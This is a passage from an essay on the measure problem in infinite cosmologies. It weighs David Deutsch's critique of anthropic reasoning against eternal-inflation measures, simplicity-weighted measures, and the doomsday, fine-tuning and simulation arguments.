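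The proof applies to a toy model, and Olum concedes that some pocket-based measures for eternal inflation obey his axioms, since they never cut off an observer's life partway through. But these measures face the problem of chance-formed brains, and they fail the axioms once pocket universes collide. He concludes that physicists need new ideas, not that the universe must be finite.

### Counting histories instead of places

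Vanchurin (2014), in *The Continuum of Discrete Trajectories in Eternal Inflation*, argues that cosmologists have been assigning probabilities to the wrong things. He assigns them to complete histories instead, because there are uncountably many of these and countable additivity rules out equal chances only for a countably infinite set.

Inflation can be pictured as a tree in which every branching point leads to two more, labelled 0 and 1. There are countably many branching points. A history is an endless path up the tree, such as 0110..., and no list can contain every history. Any list misses the path whose first digit is the opposite of the first path's first digit, whose second digit is the opposite of the second path's second digit, and so on. With a point in front of its digits, each path becomes a binary number between 0 and 1, and the probability of a group of paths is the length it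 takes up on the line from 0 to 1. Paths that begin with 0 take up half the line, and paths that begin with 01 take up a quarter.

Deutsch said that uncountable sets only make matters worse, and length does depend on how we choose to write a quantity down. Vanchurin can answer that the tree's structure determines the right length, because swapping the two branches at any point leaves these probabilities unchanged. His measure stays the same under relabellings that preserve the tree, but can change under those that scramble it. Some very irregular sets of paths have no length, so he accepts that some questions about probability in eternal inflation have no answer.

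The construction is mathematically sound, but it may not answer the anthropic question. Following one path is like tossing a coin at each branching point, which gives the chances of different futures. It doesn't determine which of the infinitely many observers scattered over the tree you are. Vanchurin also assumes the same number of branches everywhere and leaves out regions where inflation has ended for good, though he expects that more complicated measures would extend the method to them.

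### The state of the problem

Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, calls the measure problem unsolved, and *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports no consensus on a unique, natural measure. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) also reports that the problem is not fully solved, but adds that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. If that were true in general, the choice of measure would matter much less. However, every region in that paper's model ends up in the same lowest-energy state, and the paper notes that this makes the problem milder than in models with several such states, which anthropic explanations of the constants need.

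Physicists disagree even about how likely inflation was to happen. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) compares two measures on the possible states of the universe. One, from supporters of inflation, gives inflation a probability of almost exactly 1, while the other, from sceptics, gives it a probability of one in 10^85. *Measure and Probability in Cosmology* (2012) traces this kind of ambiguity to the infinite total measure of the possible states. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* concludes that only new physical principles can settle the matter.

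Inflation may not be eternal. *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) examines theories in which quantum states physically collapse, and finds a range of settings where inflation does not continue forever. That would remove one source of infinitely many universes.

Deutsch's fifth premise therefore needs a small correction. Cosmologists have proposed many measures for eternal inflation, but they added these to the theory, and so far no single measure follows from it. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*, adds that even with a unique measure over universes, making a prediction would also require choosing a reference class of typical observers.

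### The quantum exception

Deutsch makes an exception for quantum theory, which he takes to describe a multitude of universes. In chapter 11 he calls universes fungible when they are identical in every respect, like the dollars in a bank account. Because nothing distinguishes fungible universes from one another, there is nothing to relabel. When an experiment has several possible outcomes, the laws of physics determine the proportion of universes in which each outcome occurs.

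These proportions match the Born rule. The quantum state assigns each outcome a number called its amplitude, and under the Born rule the outcome's probability is the square of the amplitude's size. If two outcomes have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64.

The physicist Don Page argues that the Born rule is not enough for a very large universe. The rule works in a single laboratory because the possible outcomes exclude one another. But if the universe is large enough to contain an exact copy of the laboratory far away, one copy can record "up" while the other records "down". If the quantum state makes this certain, the probability that "up" occurs somewhere is 1, and so is the probability that "down" does. These add up to 2, so they cannot be your probabilities for what you will see. *The Born Rule Dies* (Page 2009) adds to the Born rule a principle of symmetry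 that gives equally common observations equal probabilities, so your probability of seeing each outcome is one half.

Harder cases also need a rule for averaging over observers. Suppose the quantum state gives equal probability to a universe with one observer, who sees "up", and a universe with nine, who all see "down". If we average the share of observers who see "up" in each universe, the probability of seeing "up" is 1/2. If we average the numbers of observers first and then take the share, it is 1/10. SSA would give the first answer and SIA the second, with the same quantum state. Page concludes that the rule for an observer's probabilities is logically independent of the quantum state, and he proposes one that averages over volume.

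Deutsch could correctly reply that the proportions of universes are still well defined, and that Page's problem is only about finding your place within one. But anthropic reasoning is about finding that place. If a single quantum universe contains infinitely many copies of you, the Born rule does not determine what share of them will see "up". The exception covers laboratory experiments but does not give anthropic theorists the measure they need.

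### Measures from outside physics

Other proposals define a measure without relying on physical law. One gives more weight to observers that a shorter computer program can specify. For a chosen computer that can run any program, let L be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies a particular observer, for example by describing a universe and a location in it. That observer gets a weight of 2^−L. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to at most 1, even for infinitely many observers, so we can rescale them into probabilities. Observers do not count equally under this measure, and the guest in room 1 gets far more weight than a guest whose room number takes a billion random digits to write.

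Deutsch objects that the length of a program depends on which operations are treated as elementary. A computer with a built-in instruction for picking out one particular guest could do so with a very short program, however high the room number. In his view, the laws of physics, not pure mathematics, determine which operations are simple.

Defenders can reply that the choice of computer has only a limited effect. Any such computer can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program. If the translations in both directions take at most c bits, switching computers changes L by at most c, and so changes each weight by a factor of at most 2^c. This limit is an improvement on Infinity Hotel, where reordering can produce any proportion. But a translation program of 1,000 bits allows a factor of about 10^301, whereas the doomsday calculation depended on a factor of a thousand. When a computer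 predicts a long series of data, a fixed factor matters less as the data accumulate, but a person trying to work out who they are may not have enough evidence to overcome it.

Dorr and Arntzenius also rely on simplicity, but they treat it as part of what makes a belief rational. They imagine an endless plain of black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, with one person born in each. You have not seen the outside of yours. Dorr and Arntzenius agree that no proportion of the houses is black, since there are infinitely many of each colour, but they think something other than a proportion could justify a degree of belief. If you draw larger and larger circles around any point, the share of houses inside that are black approaches 1/2. To get a different answer, you have to count the houses in an order that takes ever longer jumps across the plain. They argue that we should prefer the simple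 ordering, just as we prefer simple theories, and so be 50% confident that our house is black.

They reject the requirement that beliefs be unchanged by any relabelling. An argument much like the proof with three sets shows that this requirement would commit us to being certain that there are not infinitely many observers. No one could reasonably be certain of that in advance.

Sometimes several orderings are simple. Suppose that a wall crosses an endless road, with houses 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. If you extend your count by equal distances in both directions, 100 out of every 101 houses are in the west. If you extend it by equal numbers of houses, half are. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend a weighted average:

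P(I am F, given H) = w₁m₁(F) + w₂m₂(F) + ...

Here H is a detailed description of the world, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the proportions of observers with property F according to each simple measure. The weights w add up to 1, and simpler measures generally get more weight. Equal weights would make you about 75% confident that you live in the west.

Evidence then changes each measure's weight in the average. A measure on which nearly everyone is a chance-formed brain gives our actual observations almost no probability, so its weight soon becomes negligible. Dorr and Arntzenius think cosmologists already work this way when they discard a measure with absurd results and try another. They see no need for cosmologist Max Tegmark's idea that there is a correct measure to which nature "subscribes".

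Their proposal challenges Deutsch's first premise, because it allows predictions without true proportions. It is consistent with his fourth, since distances between houses are physical facts, not labels. But they give no formula for the weights, and they doubt that there is a single right way to measure simplicity. If a guest in Infinity Hotel gave equal weight to the old and new room orders, she would be about 25% confident of having the older book, both before and after the move. Another guest who thought the old order twice as simple could give it twice the weight, and would then be about 17% confident.

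## Whether fine-tuning, doomsday and simulation arguments survive

The lack of an agreed measure affects only arguments that rely on proportions of an infinite population. Some explanations of fine-tuning don't rely on proportions. Doomsday and simulation arguments always do, but their usual versions use proportions of finite populations.

### Explaining fine-tuning and predicting constants

Schellekens (2013), in *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory*, distinguishes explaining why a life-permitting universe exists from predicting which one we should find ourselves in. Suppose a constant could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and observers can exist only if it falls in a band of width ε. If a fundamental theory allows N values, scattered evenly over the range, the chance that none of them falls in the band is (1 − ε)^N, or about e^(−Nε). Schellekens takes ε to be 10^−120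 and N to be 10^500, a common rough estimate of how many sets of constants string theory allows. Nε is then 10^380, so at least one value almost certainly permits life.

This result hardly depends on the values being evenly scattered. If they were 10^100 times sparser inside the band than elsewhere, Nε would still be 10^280. Eternal inflation might ensure that universes with these values exist. How many there are of each kind doesn't matter, so Deutsch's argument gives no reason to reject this explanation. The explanation needs a proportion only to deal with the stray observers in hostile universes.

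Predictions are different. The best-known anthropic prediction concerns the cosmological constant, which gives empty space energy and, if positive, speeds up the universe's expansion. Its value is more than 120 orders of magnitude smaller than physicists would naively expect. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that a large positive value would have made space expand too fast for galaxies to form. From the distant quasars then known, physicists worked out that the energy density of empty space could not exceed about 550 times the present density of matter. Astronomers found evidence for a positive value in 1998, and it is only a little more than twice the present density of matter.

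Weinberg's limit on the cosmological constant doesn't depend on a proportion, but it allows values hundreds of times larger than the real one. In 1995 George Efstathiou calculated how the number of galaxies falls as the constant grows, and predicted a value in line with what astronomers later found, though with large uncertainties. His method needs a measure. It assumes that all values near zero are equally common, that the process that creates universes doesn't favour some of these values, and that we are typical observers, who are most numerous where there are most galaxies. Schellekens finds the first assumption plausible, because zero is not a special value in quantum gravity and the relevant range is tiny, but he is less sure of the second.

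The prediction can also fail if another quantity varies. The early universe had ripples in the density of its matter, of about one part in 100,000. One estimate is that life requires ripples between one part in a million and one part in 10,000. In some models of inflation, the probability changes so steeply with the size of the ripples that nearly all observers should find a value at one end of this range, while ours is near the middle. Efstathiou's success is some evidence for the assumptions he used, but it doesn't conflict with Deutsch's claim that anthropic reasoning cannot make predictions by itself.

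### Universes that barely permit life

In chapter 4 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch gives a separate argument against purely anthropic explanations of fine-tuning. Suppose a constant is "close to the edge" if it lies in the outermost tenth, at either end, of the range that permits life, so that 20% of its permitted values are close to the edge. With n constants, the share of permitted combinations in which at least one is close to the edge is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 89% for ten constants and almost 99% for twenty. Most universes with astrophysicists would therefore only just permit them, and Deutsch thinks a theory that predicts this about our own universe is a bad explanation.

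A commenter on *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's book on the forum LessWrong, objects that the average share of constants close to an edge stays at 20% no matter how many constants there are. That is true, but one constant close to its edge may be enough to make a universe barely habitable.

Deutsch's argument assumes a measure, because it treats the permitted combinations of constants as an n-dimensional box and compares volumes within it. Yet he denies in chapter 8 that a bare set of universes has such proportions. He can reply that he is borrowing his opponents' assumption to show where it leads, but his opponents don't have to count universes equally. Schellekens expects most observers to see conditions that favour their existence. Suppose the number of observers falls steadily from the middle of each constant's range to zero at both ends. Only 4% of observers would then find a given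 constant close to the edge, and with ten constants only about a third would find at least one there. With a hundred constants the figure rises to 98%, so Deutsch's conclusion depends on the number of constants as well as on the measure.

### An endless future

The usual doomsday argument compares two finite totals of people, 200 billion and 200 trillion, so Infinity Hotel is no objection to it. *Book Review* lists it among the dubious uses of anthropic reasoning right after explaining the problem with infinite sets, but chapter 8 does not mention the doomsday argument.

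Deutsch's argument extends to a third hypothesis, E, on which humanity never dies out and infinitely many people live. Someone who uses SSA needs P(N | E), the chance that a random member of this infinite population is the 60 billionth. If everyone has an equal chance, it is zero. Bayes' rule then reduces the probability of E to zero whatever the prior was, so your place in the order of births would make you certain that humanity will end. Everyone in an endless future could reason the same way, and they would all be wrong. If the chance is instead undefined, as Deutsch would say, we can't use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of E.

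The comparison between the two finite futures still works, but the 98% figure for the short future depended on there being only two possibilities. With E added, the argument can show at most that humanity will probably end soon if it ends at all.

We could give P(N | E) a positive value by giving earlier births more weight. If the nth person gets a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), the weights add up to exactly 1, and the 60 billionth person has a chance of one in 3.6 × 10^21. That is 18 million times smaller than the chance under the long finite future, so E would lose most of its probability. Weights that shrink more slowly would reduce E's probability far less, and the doomsday argument provides no reason to choose one set of weights over another.

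SIA works better here because only the number of people in exactly your situation matters. If there is only one human race, one person has your place in the order of births under each of the three hypotheses, so the probabilities don't change.

### Many civilisations

In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) agrees that reasoning like this defeats the original argument, but thinks the doomsday conclusion still follows if there are enough civilisations. He imagines that God plans to fill a million numbered rooms with people drawn at random from an enormous, finite pool of possible people. If the Devil exists, he destroys the remaining rooms after God has filled ten. You find yourself in room 7. If the Devil exists, a person who exists is 100,000 times likelier to be in room 7, but you were 100,000 times less likely to exist, so the two effects cancel.

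Now suppose this happens in so many parallel worlds that every possible person almost certainly exists somewhere. You would then exist with or without the Devil, so your existence is no longer evidence against him. Gerig assumes that you are a random one of your many copies. A tenth of them are in room 7 with the Devil, but only one in a million without him, so finding yourself in room 7 multiplies the odds in favour of the Devil by 100,000. Gerig concludes that many civilisations probably exist, and that nearly all of them, including ours, die out before they produce trillions of people.

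This argument needs only finitely many worlds. If there are infinitely many, the probability that you exist still can't exceed 1, so that step causes no trouble. But infinitely many of your copies are in room 7 whether or not the Devil exists, and infinitely many are in other rooms, so we can't find the share in room 7 by counting. Gerig could answer that, if the Devil exists, your chance of being in room 7 is a tenth in every world that contains you, and so must be a tenth overall. That inference may be unsafe, because in Olum's card example the probability was 1/3 in every apartment, but 1/2 in every pair once the machine had regrouped the same people.

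### Whether time will end

Adding a measure can itself produce a doomsday forecast. Wherever a cosmologist places the cutoff in eternal inflation, some observers reach it during their lives, and because the population grows exponentially, their share does not shrink to zero as the cutoff moves later. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010), Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues argue that only the cutoff determines which events are possible, so reaching it is a real danger. Under the measures they consider most successful, our galaxy will probably reach it within the next 5 billion years.

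They support this with a puzzle that Guth and Vanchurin had raised with them. Guth and Vanchurin's *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) describes a version with two sleepers. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of them will nap for a minute and which for an hour. A sleeper who wakes without a clock would naturally be 50% confident that his nap was the short one. Suppose, however, that the universe grows by a factor of Z in the 59 minutes between the two wakings. Z times as many short naps as long ones will then have ended before any cutoff, because long naps that began in the hour before it are still under way. The probability that a sleeper who wakes had the short nap is therefore Z/(Z + 1), or 90% if Z is 9. If the experimenter then lets him sleep again and wakes him just over an hour after the toss, whichever nap he had, the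 probability returns to 50%.

These shifts make sense if time can end. By waking up, the sleeper learns that time did not end during his nap, which is more likely if the nap was short. Guth and Vanchurin argue that the measure doesn't force us to accept that time can end. We can define an infinite universe by a rule that determines each moment from the one before, just as mathematicians define the whole numbers by a rule that every number has a successor. The cutoff comes in only afterwards, as a step in calculating a limit. However large N is, about half the whole numbers up to N are too big to double without exceeding N, but every whole number can still be doubled.

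This reply answers the claim that a cutoff requires an end of time. But it makes a sleeper's confidence depend on how long the experimenter waits, even though the sleeper learns nothing about the coin. Olum objected to this kind of shift. Under the scale-factor measure, the effect would be far too small to notice. Deutsch does not discuss this dispute, but his argument supports Guth and Vanchurin on one point. If cosmologists chose the cutoff and it does not follow from the laws of physics, there is no reason to think anything happens to people who reach it.

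### Forecasts and theories without probabilities

Deutsch also rejects forecasts of doom for reasons unrelated to infinite sets. In chapter 9 he criticizes the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation a 50% chance of surviving the 21st century. He argues that we can calculate the odds in Russian roulette because we know the possible outcomes, but the future of civilisation depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet, so we don't know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. He uses "prophecy" for forecasts that ignore this, and "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations.

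The podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, asked Deutsch about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Deutsch rejected such estimates. He pointed out that nobody in 1900 could have included nuclear power in a forecast of energy use, because predicting the discovery would have meant already having made it. He accepted a probability that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, since it follows from a good explanation, but said that we have no way to estimate the risk from objects from elsewhere in the galaxy.

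This criticism affects the doomsday argument's prior. Bostrom's 98% depended on a starting probability of 5% for the short future, so it can't be justified unless the 5% can. But the argument also multiplies the odds of the short future over the long one by a thousand. That factor depends only on the total number of people in each future, so unpredictable discoveries do not affect it.

Deutsch also holds that theories have no probabilities. He cites a proof that the philosophers Karl Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads. The probability that it is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Popper and Miller separate the part of a hypothesis that the evidence implies from the part that goes beyond the evidence. Here, the second part is "if the coin landed heads, it is two-headed". Before the toss,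 this could be false only if the coin was fair and landed heads, so its probability was 3/4. The evidence lowers that probability to 2/3.

A Bayesian can accept the arithmetic and reply that the question was whether the coin is two-headed, and that this did become more likely. Anyone who bets at the new odds will do better than someone who keeps to the old ones. *Book Review* gives another of Deutsch's reasons, which is that our current physics has no chance of being exactly true because general relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other. A Bayesian can instead assign a probability to a weaker claim, such as that general relativity will predict a planet's orbit to within a certain error.

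Bayesians hold that not knowing what will be discovered should make us less confident in our probability estimates, but that we can still make them. Governments have to decide now how much to spend on different dangers, and their choices imply some view of how likely each one is. Deutsch himself wants faster work on defences against asteroids and artificial pandemics, and dividing money between the two seems to require at least a rough ranking of the risks.

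### Simulated people

If there are finitely many people and a hundred are simulated for every one who is not, 100/101 of them are simulated, and relabelling them cannot change that. In an infinite universe with infinitely many of each kind, the fraction is undefined without a measure. This too extends Deutsch's argument. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2021), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how quantum theory's many universes relate to the idea of infinite space in which everything possible happens. Deutsch answered, without mentioning simulations, that infinite space "complicates the discussion of probability", but that its infinity is separate from the quantum one.

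One solution is to group each original civilisation with the simulations it runs. If every group has a hundred simulated people for each original, the simulated fraction of the whole universe seems to be 100/101. But regrouping the same people can give a different fraction, and a cutoff in time can include the originals while excluding their simulations, which run later. Under the clock-time cutoff that led Guth to the youngness paradox, civilisations old enough to run simulations are so rare that almost nobody is simulated, even if each one runs as many as a planet-sized computer allows. Cosmologists reject that cutoff for other reasons, but it shows that the choice of measure can reverse the simulation argument's conclusion.

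*On whether we're living in a simulation*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2024), raises a related difficulty. Bostrom starts from the universe we observe and asks what its inhabitants will simulate. But a simulated universe should be smaller than the one whose computers run it, so if we are simulated, our simulators live in a larger universe and are not our descendants. Aaronson thinks we should have started by assigning a probability to each position in a chain of simulations within simulations, but he says he has no such probabilities, partly because of the infinities.

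Deutsch's own objection to the simulation hypothesis is that we could never understand the world outside the simulation. We could not find out whether the computer was made of silicon or iron, or whether it obeyed our laws of computation. He told Cowen that he can't distinguish the hypothesis, by experiment or by argument, from the claim that Zeus or Odin is in charge. Cowen objected that Deutsch was rejecting an empirical claim on methodological grounds. Deutsch answered that the claim is not empirical unless it comes with a test, such as a way to cause strange effects by accessing the computer's graphics processor.

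However, a claim can be true even if nobody can test it, as the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in a discussion that Aaronson reports. If we simulated beings who could never discover it, the claim that they were simulated would still be true. One of them could repeat Deutsch's reasoning and reach a false conclusion. Chalmers also argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that the objects around us would still be real in a simulation, so our physics would explain part of reality, but not all of it. Unlike the claim about Zeus, Bostrom's conclusion follows from premises about computers and civilisations that people can examine. Deutsch has a good reason not to use a simulation to explain anything we observe, but this doesn't show that we are not in one.

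### Freak observers and ordinary evidence

The strongest reply to Deutsch in the literature on anthropic reasoning is that if proportions have no meaning in an infinite universe, ordinary science may be undermined too. In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom argues that many sciences depend on SSA or something like it. He answers the problem of stray observers, or "freak observers", by arguing that there are trillions of ordinary observations for each of theirs.

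In an infinite universe, this answer uses "rare" in the way that Deutsch rejects. Suppose that physicists toss a coin a thousand times, get about 500 heads, and want to conclude that coins of this type are not heavily biased. If all such coins were heavily biased, infinitely many laboratories would still get about 500 heads. Both hypotheses imply that somebody sees this result, and without a measure, neither makes it more common than the other does. Guth and Vanchurin likewise say that a theory without a measure could only separate possible events from impossible ones. That would undermine the evidence for inflation, which is one of the main reasons to believe in an infinite universe.

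Anyone who accepts both an infinite universe and ordinary evidence therefore seems to need some measure. Anthropic theorists could then use it too, though it might not be precise enough for them. Bostrom argues in *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that scientifically rigorous uses of his theory place weaker requirements on the reference class than paradoxical ones do. Something similar may be true of measures. Many measures would make 500 heads a rare result for a heavily biased coin, but they could give different values for a constant or for the share of people who are simulated.

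Deutsch can avoid part of the problem, because he doesn't think that evidence makes theories probable. In his view, scientists guess explanations, criticize them and drop the ones that fail. The idea that we are freak observers is a bad explanation, since it would fit any observation equally well. In chapter 4 he makes a similar point with an argument from the physicist Richard Feynman. Almost all possible universes that contain your brain exactly as it is now have hot chaos just outside it that will kill you almost at once. If you survive for a moment, you have refuted that prediction, but the same reasoning then applies to the next moment. Deutsch concludes that purely anthropic explanations are bad, and sees no reason to distrust our observations.

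But criticism includes experiments, and a result can count against a theory only if the theory implies that we should not have expected it. The theory that the coin is heavily biased implies that some laboratories will get 500 heads. To reject it, Deutsch has to say that *this* laboratory was unlikely to get them. He can do so if the laws of physics set a chance for each toss, as the million-sided die did for each parcel in Infinity Hotel. He can also use the proportions that quantum theory supplies, and he told Cowen that outcomes in very few quantum universes should not affect his decisions.

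This is enough for most experiments, because physicists can assume they have a laboratory and a coin. A freak observer who only seems to remember the tosses has neither, so the chances for each toss don't apply. Deutsch could still dismiss any theory on which most observers are freaks, since such a theory would give us no reason to trust the evidence for it. But if a theory implies infinitely many freak observers and infinitely many ordinary ones, he needs a measure to say whether most of them are freaks.
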